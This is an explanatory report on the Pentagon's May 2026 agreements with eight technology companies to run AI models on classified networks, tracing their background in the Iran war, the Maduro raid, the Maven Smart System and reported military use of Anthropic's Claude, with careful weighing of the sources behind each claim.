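# The Iran War and the Venezuela Raid as Background to the Pentagon's May 2026 AI Agreements

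## The May 2026 agreements and the operations reporters linked to them

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies to run their artificial intelligence (AI) systems on its classified networks, and within hours it added an eighth. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The announcement came about four months after US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro, and two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By then reporters, relying mostly on unnamed sources, had written that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in both operations.

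Anthropic was not one of the eight. It had fallen out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In mid-February, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 1 May OpenAI's tools were still not running there, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg News in a story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The reporting on such models in Venezuela and Iran is therefore mostly about a supplier the Pentagon was trying to replace. It applies to the new suppliers only to the extent that the Pentagon wants the same work from them.

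### What the Pentagon announced

The first list, which the U.S. Department of War emailed out that Friday, named seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok model), OpenAI, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, Microsoft, and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services. The version now on the Pentagon's website, the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, adds Oracle at the end and is otherwise the same. Accounts of the late addition differ slightly. The office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted that Oracle "has officially agreed to join the list", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle, which published its own announcement the same day (Oracle, 2026), later told a trade publication that the Pentagon had neglected to include it.

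The agreements cover what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels are security grades for military cloud computing, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Level 6 is for secret data, and Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Bloomberg likewise wrote of secret and top-secret networks. Deutsche Welle's Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, said neither level goes above secret, which conflicts with Breaking Defense and Bloomberg and looks like a mistake.

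The Pentagon says the companies' systems are for "lawful operational use". They are meant to help combine data, improve the military's grasp of a situation and "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments" in three fields: warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations (roughly, running the organisation). The Pentagon also wants to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier it cannot easily leave. Its release includes no example of a military operation, no mention of Iran, Venezuela or Anthropic, and no prices or availability date for the models. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details.

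Bloomberg reported that only Nvidia, Microsoft, Reflection and Amazon had made new agreements. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had made theirs earlier, and OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had already announced. The New York Times, in a story that ran in the Miami Herald as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, judged the cloud companies' agreements less significant than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Google, because the cloud companies host the models, while the terms with the model-makers settle how the Pentagon may use them. The 1 May announcement is therefore better read as a list of deals made over several months than as a single decision taken that week, which matters for any argument about what caused it.

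### The basic terms

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to summarise, answer questions and write. Claude is one, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok are built on others. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, calls Claude a "foundation model", a broader term for a model trained on massive datasets for general tasks, which can include work with images and sound.

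A classified network is a closed government computer network for secret material. According to a May report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the data centres behind the classified cloud are separate from unclassified ones and run under stricter security rules, and companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work. This is one reason a working system can come months after an agreement.

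On such a network, a language model may be one component of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and makes recommendations but formally leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a program for "data-fusion and decision-support". Maven's AI tools include Claude.

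Military staffs use these systems for both targeting and mission planning, which news stories often conflate. Targeting means finding, identifying, ranking and approving what to strike, then checking the result. Mission planning means working out how to carry out an operation, including the forces, route, timing, weapons and supplies, and the likely response. An air campaign needs long lists of targets, whereas a raid to seize one man has its target from the start, so much of the work is planning. A report that the military "used Claude" in both Iran and Venezuela could therefore describe different tasks.

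Neither task amounts to a fully autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, relied on that boundary when he told Congress on 30 April, the day before the announcement, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. Many critics accept that a person still approves each strike but worry that the person will accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency they call automation bias. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told the Associated Press that people are prone to assume machines work better than they do. Hegseth's statement and Toner's worry could both be justified, because an officer who approves a recommendation after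 a glance has still formally made the decision.

### January to May 2026

- Early January: US forces raid Venezuela and capture Maduro.
- 13 February: Axios reports that the military used Claude in the raid. Two days later, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official says that "everything's on the table", up to ending the partnership with Anthropic.
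- 27 February: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces late in the evening that his company will put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) recounts.
- 28 February: the United States and Israel begin air strikes on Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel, at US bases and at American allies in the region, and blocks shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.
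- 7 April: President Trump orders a two-week ceasefire, which Pakistan has helped to broker. On 21 April he extends it without an end date, while a US naval blockade of Iran continues.
- 1 May: the Pentagon announces the AI agreements. On the same day Trump writes to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", as reported in Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).
- 7 May: US aircraft strike the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official tells Axios that this does not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

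The two events of 1 May probably shared a date by accident. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to obtain Congress's approval for a conflict, and PBS (2026) reported that this period ended that Friday. The deadline is enough to explain the timing of the letter, in which Trump also wrote that the threat from Iran "remains significant". The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but fighting resumed in July. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes, less intense than those of the first weeks. Reporters therefore covered the agreements during a lull in the war, without knowing how long it would last.

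### Which reporters made which link

In a story about the agreements, published by MercoPress as *Pentagon seals artificial intelligence agreements with seven tech giants* (2026), the Spanish news agency EFE wrote that the Pentagon's urgency "coincides with" the Iran war and the operation to capture Maduro, and that the military had used Anthropic's models in both. EFE gave no source for the claim about Anthropic's models.

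Most of the other reports linked the agreements to Iran alone. Bloomberg reported that Claude was being used in operations against Iran, through Maven, while the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace it. The New York Times gave target lists for a conflict "such as in Iran" as a possible use of the new tools, and added that the Pentagon had not explained precisely how AI had found targets there. Neither story mentioned the raid. The trade site eWeek, in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, noted that Claude had reportedly been important in some of the planning for the war.

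The Associated Press story that SecurityWeek ran as *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI* mentions Israel's earlier wars in Gaza and Lebanon, but not Iran or Maduro. The agency noted that American technology companies had helped Israel track targets in those wars and that the number of civilian deaths had soared. It also cited a March report by the Brennan Center on how AI shortens the time needed to find and strike a target. Many newspapers and websites take their text from the Associated Press, so a good share of readers will have read about the agreements with Gaza as the background.

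Several other accounts left out foreign operations and treated the quarrel with Anthropic as the background. They include the Reuters story that Dawn ran as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026), Deutsche Welle's report, and the Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026). Agence France-Presse did the same in the story that The News International ran as *Pentagon signs classified AI deals with tech giants, snubs Anthropic* (2026), but it also cited "a statement" as saying that the military would use the systems for "mission planning, weapons targeting and other purposes". Neither version of the Pentagon's release contains those words. They may well describe what the military will do, and Reuters wrote without attribution that troops already use AI for planning, logistics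 and targeting, but the release does not show that the Pentagon announced these uses.

None of these stories quotes an official giving the war or the raid as the reason for the agreements, and the order of events rules out the simplest version of that claim. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had signed AI deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Bloomberg dates the effort to widen the terms of use to that autumn, before either operation. OpenAI's agreement for the classified network came the night before the first strikes on Iran.

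The raid nonetheless had some influence, according to one on-record account. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast in March that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used its AI there. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning, and Fortune (2026) quoted him asking "what if this software went down" in the next such fight. He said he took the worry to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders were startled to find themselves so dependent on one supplier. On 1 May he told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Michael was a party to the dispute and had reason to tell it this way. Even in his account, the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's question after the raid, and Claude's performance during it played no part.

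There is no comparable witness for the war. Commanders who depend on a model during a conflict, and whose superiors have ordered it removed within six months, will presumably want substitutes quickly. That would make the war a reason for haste, though no official said so in the coverage of 1 May.

### Four kinds of evidence

Much of what is publicly known about Claude's role in the two operations comes from unnamed sources. Axios based its first report on the raid on two sources with knowledge of the situation. For Iran, the New York Times relied on two people familiar with the technology in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Unnamed sources can be right, and they are often the only ones available on classified matters, but readers cannot judge how much they saw or what their motives were. The senior official who told Axios about Anthropic's question worked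 for one side of the dispute. Repetition can also hide where such a claim came from. EFE later stated as fact that the military had used Anthropic's models in both operations, without mentioning the unnamed sources.

Officials who speak on the record, such as Hegseth before Congress or Michael on CNBC, will have to answer for what they say, so their statements tend to be accurately worded but short on detail. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said it uses a variety of AI tools to speed up its processes. This is firm evidence that AI had a part in the war, but it shows almost nothing about how AI was used.

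Documents are scarcer. The Washington Post reviewed a portion of one of the new agreements. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract papers for earlier deals with four AI companies and found that data and expertise went in both directions. A contract is good evidence of what the parties promised each other, but it cannot show how an analyst used the software on a given night, and a portion of a contract may lack a clause that qualifies the rest.

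The rest is inference by reporters and their readers. Reuters inferred that the Pentagon's phrase about vendor lock was "a likely nod to its overdependence on Anthropic", and Michael's remarks that day support that reading. EFE's "coincides with" is a weaker case, because it states only that the dates match, though it suggests a cause. In July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it uses these tools. As long as that is so, any account will have to rely on inference more than it should.

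## How the Maven Smart System and Claude are used to find targets and plan missions

### From drone video to command software

Project Maven began in 2017 to spare analysts from watching hours of surveillance video. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created it and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The project's first tool was computer vision, in which a program trained on labelled pictures picks out objects such as vehicles in new ones. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project who later became the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of the human analysts: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart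 System transition*, 2026).

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and he partnered with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. The project's money and attention shifted from analysing intelligence to directing artillery. The corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says the test "did not go especially well". By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. At least 21 companies worked on the software, revising it in 90-day rounds. Palantir started as one of them and rose to joint lead contractor when it became the main supplier of the user interface and the workflow software, which passes tasks from person to person. Several other companies competed to supply the image-recognition algorithms.

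Maven now uses much more than video. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center report, lists mobile-phone locations, social media, and radar and infrared sensors that work through cloud and darkness. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) adds troop records, logistics and supply-chain status. Stanley promotes the system by saying that a commander can see all of this on one screen instead of eight or nine.

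Spending on Maven and its number of users have both grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. According to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024), it would reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million (Defense Daily, *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*, 2025), raising the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

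James Mazol, a senior official, said in September that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and he linked the increase to the Iran war (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them work on targets, as Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Since 1 October, the Marine Corps has offered Maven accounts to authorised staff at every level.

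On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, as explained in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, took over a different part of the original project in 2023 as a program of record called simply Maven, so some accounts say that Maven has had this status since then. The Smart System, the software that commanders and their staffs see, remained outside that program. Feinberg's memo moves management of the Smart System from that agency to the Pentagon's AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according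 to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

Feinberg wrote that making Maven a program of record would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the change was not strictly necessary, and that Maven had grown so fast partly because it had so little structure. A former senior defence official worried that the new status could allow the military to start "doing targeting off of it", rather than having the software suggest targets for people to review.

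### How Claude reached classified work

Claude was available on the military's secret networks through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's own data. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, gives this as the reason Claude was on officials' screens during the Maduro raid. An officer would therefore have encountered Claude as a feature of Palantir's software, which probably also explains why Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid.

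Klare dates Claude's addition to Maven to late 2024. The best-supported account gives Claude a modest role. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude "quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents" and that Maven draws on the results. Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, similarly says that Claude turns intelligence reports into plain language. Klare credits the combined system with much more, writing that commanders can ask it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He names no source for this and wrongly calls Claude an "operating system", so his account of how the parts fit together needs some caution.

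It is less clear whether Claude drafts options and simulates scenarios. Stanley showed Maven proposing courses of action in a public demonstration in March, and users can compare scenarios in it, but DefenseScoop's account does not identify which component does this. A language model could plausibly write the options, while ordinary software would be better at calculating fuel, distance and timing.

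People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up about 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application, often to make it easier to use. He gives this figure in the opinion part of his February article. It applies to Palantir's applications in general, and he does not specify whether it refers to code, functions or something else. The figure is evidence against the idea that a chatbot was running Maven, but it does not measure the models' influence. For example, if an officer reads only a model's summary of a long report, an omission in that summary can affect every later step.

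The Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work, including the target-finding and mission planning done with Claude, to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### One target, step by step

The example here is a hypothetical enemy radar station that US aircraft may attack. For planned air strikes, US doctrine allows 72 hours between a commander's guidance and the day of the attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the stages in detail. Albergotti, relying on former military officials, also describes the reviews.

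The system receives satellite photographs of the station and signals picked up by other sensors. The station may already be on the target list that US Central Command has compiled over decades. Ordinary software puts all this information on a map with the positions of US forces, and a language model may condense years of reports about the station into a page. People decide where to point the sensors and which feeds to put on the screen.

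Image recognition matters most at the next step, detection, where it marks the radar in a new picture and attaches a confidence score. Image classifiers sometimes report a wrong answer with high confidence, and one trained on winter scenes in Europe may fail in a desert. Probasco found that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. In Stanley's demonstration, a person turned an object on the screen into a "detection" with three clicks, and the software moved it into a workflow. Language models contribute little to detection. Analysts may have identified a fixed site like this one by hand years earlier, and Albergotti's sources said the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

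Maven can then suggest the station as a target, and a language model can gather the relevant passages from intelligence reports, but planners nominate the target and check it against a list of places that US forces must not strike. Air planning staffs have recently kept much of this information in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a planner with an old copy may miss a site's move to the no-strike list, and that civilians or friendly troops may die as a result. A single shared database removes that problem, but any error in it reaches everyone.

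The targets are then ranked, without image recognition, and the list closes 36 hours before the day of the attack. Commanders set the priorities, and ordinary software can sort the targets by them. If a language model does the ranking, as Klare's account implies, officers still need to know what criteria it used.

Before choosing a weapon for the station, planners decide what they want to achieve, because putting a building out of use for a few days takes different weapons from destroying its contents. Maven can recommend weapons and show which units have them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon, and they would leave that decision to experienced people. Planners also apply the rules on expected damage to the surroundings at this stage.

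People do most of the legal and civilian-harm checks. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for image recognition to compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. A language model could also search public sources for signs of civilian use, though none of Albergotti's sources describes that as routine. The satellite comparison happens only if someone first suspects a problem, and reviewers with out-of-date information have little reason to suspect one. Albergotti's sources explain the strike on the school in Minab this way.

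Workflow software sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval, and an officer authorises it, rejects it or passes it higher. Image recognition and language models may already have shaped most of what the officer sees, though they have no formal role in the decision.

Between 18 and 12 hours before the day of the attack, software turns the plan into orders with call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times. Most of these are in a rigid, machine-readable format, but a language model could draft the special instructions that pilots read. Aircrews then carry out the strike. Artillery works faster than this because Maven can send the order directly to the Army's fire-control system once a person has approved the target.

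After a strike, analysts examine new images to judge the damage, possibly with the help of image recognition, and Maven stores their findings. Commanders then decide whether to strike again. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing two months later, say only that language models could speed up damage assessment. They acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about current systems, so Klare may be right, but his account is less cautious than theirs.

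### Planning the mission

Stanley said his demonstration went from finding a target to striking it "all from one system". That description fits the Army's artillery better than it fits air power. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at the Air Force's digital tools and found none that appeared to manage the whole planning cycle. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that planners ran an entire air campaign inside Maven. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

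Much of mission planning in an air campaign is scheduling. Each strike aircraft needs a crew, a weapon and fuel, and often an escort, a tanker and an aircraft to jam enemy radar. If a commander adds an urgent target late, the planners have to take aircraft from another mission, which changes the refuelling plan and affects other flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this to parcel delivery, where companies use algorithms to reroute their fleets all day. They estimate that similar software could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review.

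The system they propose does not exist yet, and this kind of scheduling does not require a language model. They give language models narrow tasks in which invented facts would do less harm, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see. They consider access to data the main obstacle, because individual units keep much of it in their own spreadsheets.

### Twenty people and two thousand

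The best-known claim about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the XVIII Airborne Corps. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. They begin with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. General John Cogbill of the corps said the first exercises were about passing a target digitally to the shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). That now takes less than a minute, according to his remarks in C4ISRNet.

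Probasco wrote that the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the US military's targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that many regard as the most efficient in the country's history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003.

Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They were studying how the Army got the software built, and Probasco considered it inappropriate to publish details of how an operational system works. She therefore doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate or the number of targets for either cell. The head counts may not be comparable, since one covers the people in a cell and the other appears to include support staff. Company engineers also worked beside the soldiers in the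 exercises. Practice targets are a poor test of whether a small team would notice that a building had become a school.

In their 2026 paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave out some of the comparison's earlier qualifications and write that 20 people did work that had once required 2,000. Probasco also reported a goal for the Army to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Vision of Humanity suggests that the head of Central Command "seemingly confirmed" the military had reached this goal in Iran, but he had said only that AI could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds.

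The exercises make it credible that software saves a lot of labour in collecting information, copying it between systems and passing it on. They do not show how well 20 people judge the information they receive.

### An illustration: review time as volume rises

Suppose that five of the 20 people only review proposed targets, and that each target gets one reviewer. Together they have 18,000 seconds of review time per hour (5 × 3,600), so the average time per target is 18,000 seconds divided by the number of targets proposed that hour.

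| Proposed targets per hour | Average review time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 | 18 seconds |

If a lawyer and an operations officer both had to review every target, each would have nine seconds per target instead of 18. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each target, the unit would need about 167 reviewers working at once to get through 1,000 targets in an hour, more than eight times as many people as the whole cell has.

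Sorting helps somewhat. If the reviewers rejected 900 of the 1,000 after five seconds each, they would have two and a quarter minutes for each of the other 100. That is enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but probably not enough to question either.

Actual campaigns have run far below this rate. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days in Iran, which Harper reported, averages about 14 an hour, not counting the proposals that officers rejected. Reviews of planned targets are also spread over days, so reviewers would be short of time mainly when many targets come at once or when targets move. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more concerned that, because AI does not speed up every step equally, commanders who see it move information in seconds may underestimate the people and time that a judgement still needs.

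## The January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and the reports that Claude was used

The raid, codenamed Operation Absolute Resolve, began at about two in the morning on 3 January 2026 and lasted roughly two and a half hours. US forces bombed infrastructure across northern Venezuela to suppress its air defences, hitting several sites in the capital, Caracas. Meanwhile, another US force attacked Maduro's compound in the city, capturing him and his wife, Cilia Flores. They were taken to New York, where both pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges.

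Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people were killed. Venezuelan officials had at first reported at least 23 deaths among their security forces, and the Cuban government said it had lost 32 military and intelligence personnel. The US force had seven wounded and no dead. The Trump administration described the operation as law enforcement with military support, while UN officials and international law experts said it violated the UN Charter.

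### The reports of February 2026

The Wall Street Journal published the first report about Claude on 13 February, nearly six weeks after the raid. The story, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, cited "people familiar with the matter" as saying that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. It did not specify what Claude was used for, saying only that AI tools in general can do "everything from summarizing documents to controlling autonomous drones". The Pentagon declined to comment. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation, "classified or otherwise", and that every customer had to comply with its usage policies.

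Reuters repeated the claim to a much larger audience the same day, but added no evidence for it. Méndez and Babu (2026) wrote in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* that the agency "could not immediately verify the report" and that the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir had not yet replied.

Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two sources of its own with knowledge of the situation, who said that the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. It noted that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, but this doesn't show how it was used in the raid.

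Axios later added comments from a senior administration official, who complained that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid. The official said the question suggested that the company might not approve "if it was". The official had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, but this conditional wording does not confirm that the military used Claude.

The Journal published a fuller version, which the American news site SAN summarised in *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. According to SAN, the Journal still did not know exactly how the military had used Claude. On 17 February, Albergotti reported in Semafor that officials had Claude on their screens during the raid, but he did not say who had told him this. In the part of the article marked as his own view, he wrote that Claude "played no meaningful role in seizing Maduro".

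A week later Axios was treating some of these claims as settled. In its article *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a photo caption describes the raid as one "in which Claude was used", without attributing this to sources. The article also states as fact that the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir, which Axios had called unclear on 13 February.

### Four points compared

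| Account | Did the military use Claude? | When? | By which route? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, in To Vima, 13 February | Yes, according to people familiar with the matter | In the operation, with no further detail | Palantir | Not stated |
| Axios, 13 February | Yes, according to two sources | In the preparations and the active operation | Unclear | Could not confirm |
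| Albergotti, 17 February | Yes, on officials' screens | While officials monitored the raid | Palantir's platform and Amazon's classified cloud | Nothing meaningful, in his opinion |
| Axios, 24 February | Yes, stated as fact | During the raid | Palantir | Not stated |

The accounts agree that the military used Claude in the raid, and they are probably right. Three news organisations reported this within five days, although outsiders cannot tell whether they relied on the same few sources. Anthropic has never denied it, though it firmly denied other claims about the episode, including that it had raised concerns with Palantir. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence, because a company that refuses to comment on operations would also stay silent about a false report.

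The claim that the military used Claude during the active operation comes from Axios' two sources, and Albergotti's detail about the screens fits it well. The simplest explanation for both is that officials in a command post had Palantir's software, which included Claude, open during the raid. This is an inference, and it would not rule out other people using Claude in other ways.

Méndez and Babu noted that the military could get Claude on classified systems only through third parties, which makes the route through Palantir more plausible. However, Axios did not explain what had resolved its earlier doubt.

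Nobody has reported what Claude was used for. Albergotti's opinion comes closest to an answer, but it rests on general reasoning. He argued that the technology "isn't good enough yet" to cause so much concern, and that language models are usually a small part of a Palantir application. A defence official rated Claude more highly, telling Axios that the Pentagon was still negotiating only because "we need them and we need them now". That remark was about Claude's value to the military in general, so it does not show that Claude mattered in Caracas, but it does make it harder to dismiss the possibility by arguing that the model was too weak.

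### What "used in the raid" could mean

A language model attempts whatever task a user gives it, so the same model can serve an analyst, a planner and a clerk. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its later lawsuit against the Pentagon, lists work that Claude does for the government inside contractors' software, including processing complex data quickly, identifying trends, speeding up document review and helping officials make decisions when time is short. Elsewhere the complaint mentions intelligence analysis, support for military operations, and offensive and defensive cyber operations.

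A source could truthfully say that Claude was used in the operation if, to take some invented examples, an officer watching the raid had asked it to summarise the last hour of incoming reports, a translator had checked a Spanish phrase with it, or a planner had asked it weeks earlier how quickly Venezuelan troops could reach the compound. The same would be true if someone had asked it which air-defence sites to bomb first, but only this last example involves choosing targets.

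The raid involved some targeting, because the military needed a list of sites to bomb on the way in. Claude could also have been used for cyber operations. US Cyber Command took part in the raid, and one of Axios' sources thought Claude was ahead of its rivals in offensive cyber work. None of the original reports connects the two, and they may be unrelated.

Experts at the time also disagreed about which part of the range to worry about. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied Maven, told Scientific American that there are "all of these kind of boring applications of large language models". Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was more concerned about software gathering the intelligence and people approving the resulting list of targets. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, he accepted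 that this approval provides human supervision, but said that how carefully people check the targets is "a separate question". Both were talking about what such a system could do, and neither claimed to know what it did in Venezuela.

### What later accounts added

Some later accounts described a specific role for Claude despite this uncertainty. The clearest example is *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report published by Small Wars Journal, a military affairs website. According to this summary, the mission "reportedly included AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing in Caracas. Neither the text that To Vima carried nor SAN's account of the fuller version contains this claim.

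The mistake may have come from two adjacent sentences in the Journal's article. One mentioned the bombing of Caracas, and the next noted that Anthropic's guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence. A reader could easily conclude that Claude had helped with the bombing, but the Journal did not report that. The summary is also careless about Hegseth. He had said that the Pentagon would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", but the website said he was pushing for such models.

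Other changes were smaller. Fox News' headline, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, credits Claude with a contribution, but the story takes its account of Claude's deployment from the Journal, which did not describe any contribution. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Axios for the statement that Claude had helped "plan and execute" the operation. Axios' sources said only that the military used Claude during both the preparations and the active operation. The statement may have been meant as a paraphrase of this, but a tool can be used in both phases without affecting the plan or the result.

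These accounts don't support the claim that AI selected targets in Venezuela. The claim could still be true, but it currently has no identifiable source.

### Later statements and court records

No official appears to have said explicitly, on the record, that the military used Claude to capture Maduro. Emil Michael came close in his March podcast interview when he spoke of "the next fight like this one", as quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). His words imply that Claude had a role in the raid, but he did not describe that role.

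Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March over its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems. The Pentagon justified the label mainly with a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". He added that the contract "clearly permitted" this use. In a later declaration, he said that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

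Judge Rita Lin called this the "Operation Incident". She also wrote that nobody disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use of its tools "in that situation". Together, these passages are the strongest evidence that the military used Claude in a real operation, because they include a senior official's written statement and an undisputed assurance from the company.

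Lin's account does not name the operation, so the link to the Maduro raid is an inference, though a good one. Amodei gave his assurance before the government acted against Anthropic on 27 February, and the strikes on Iran began a day later, so the incident cannot have been about that war. The details also match what Michael said on the podcast about the raid and Anthropic's question to Palantir. Axios reported that Hegseth raised the Pentagon's complaint about the raid when he met Amodei on 24 February.

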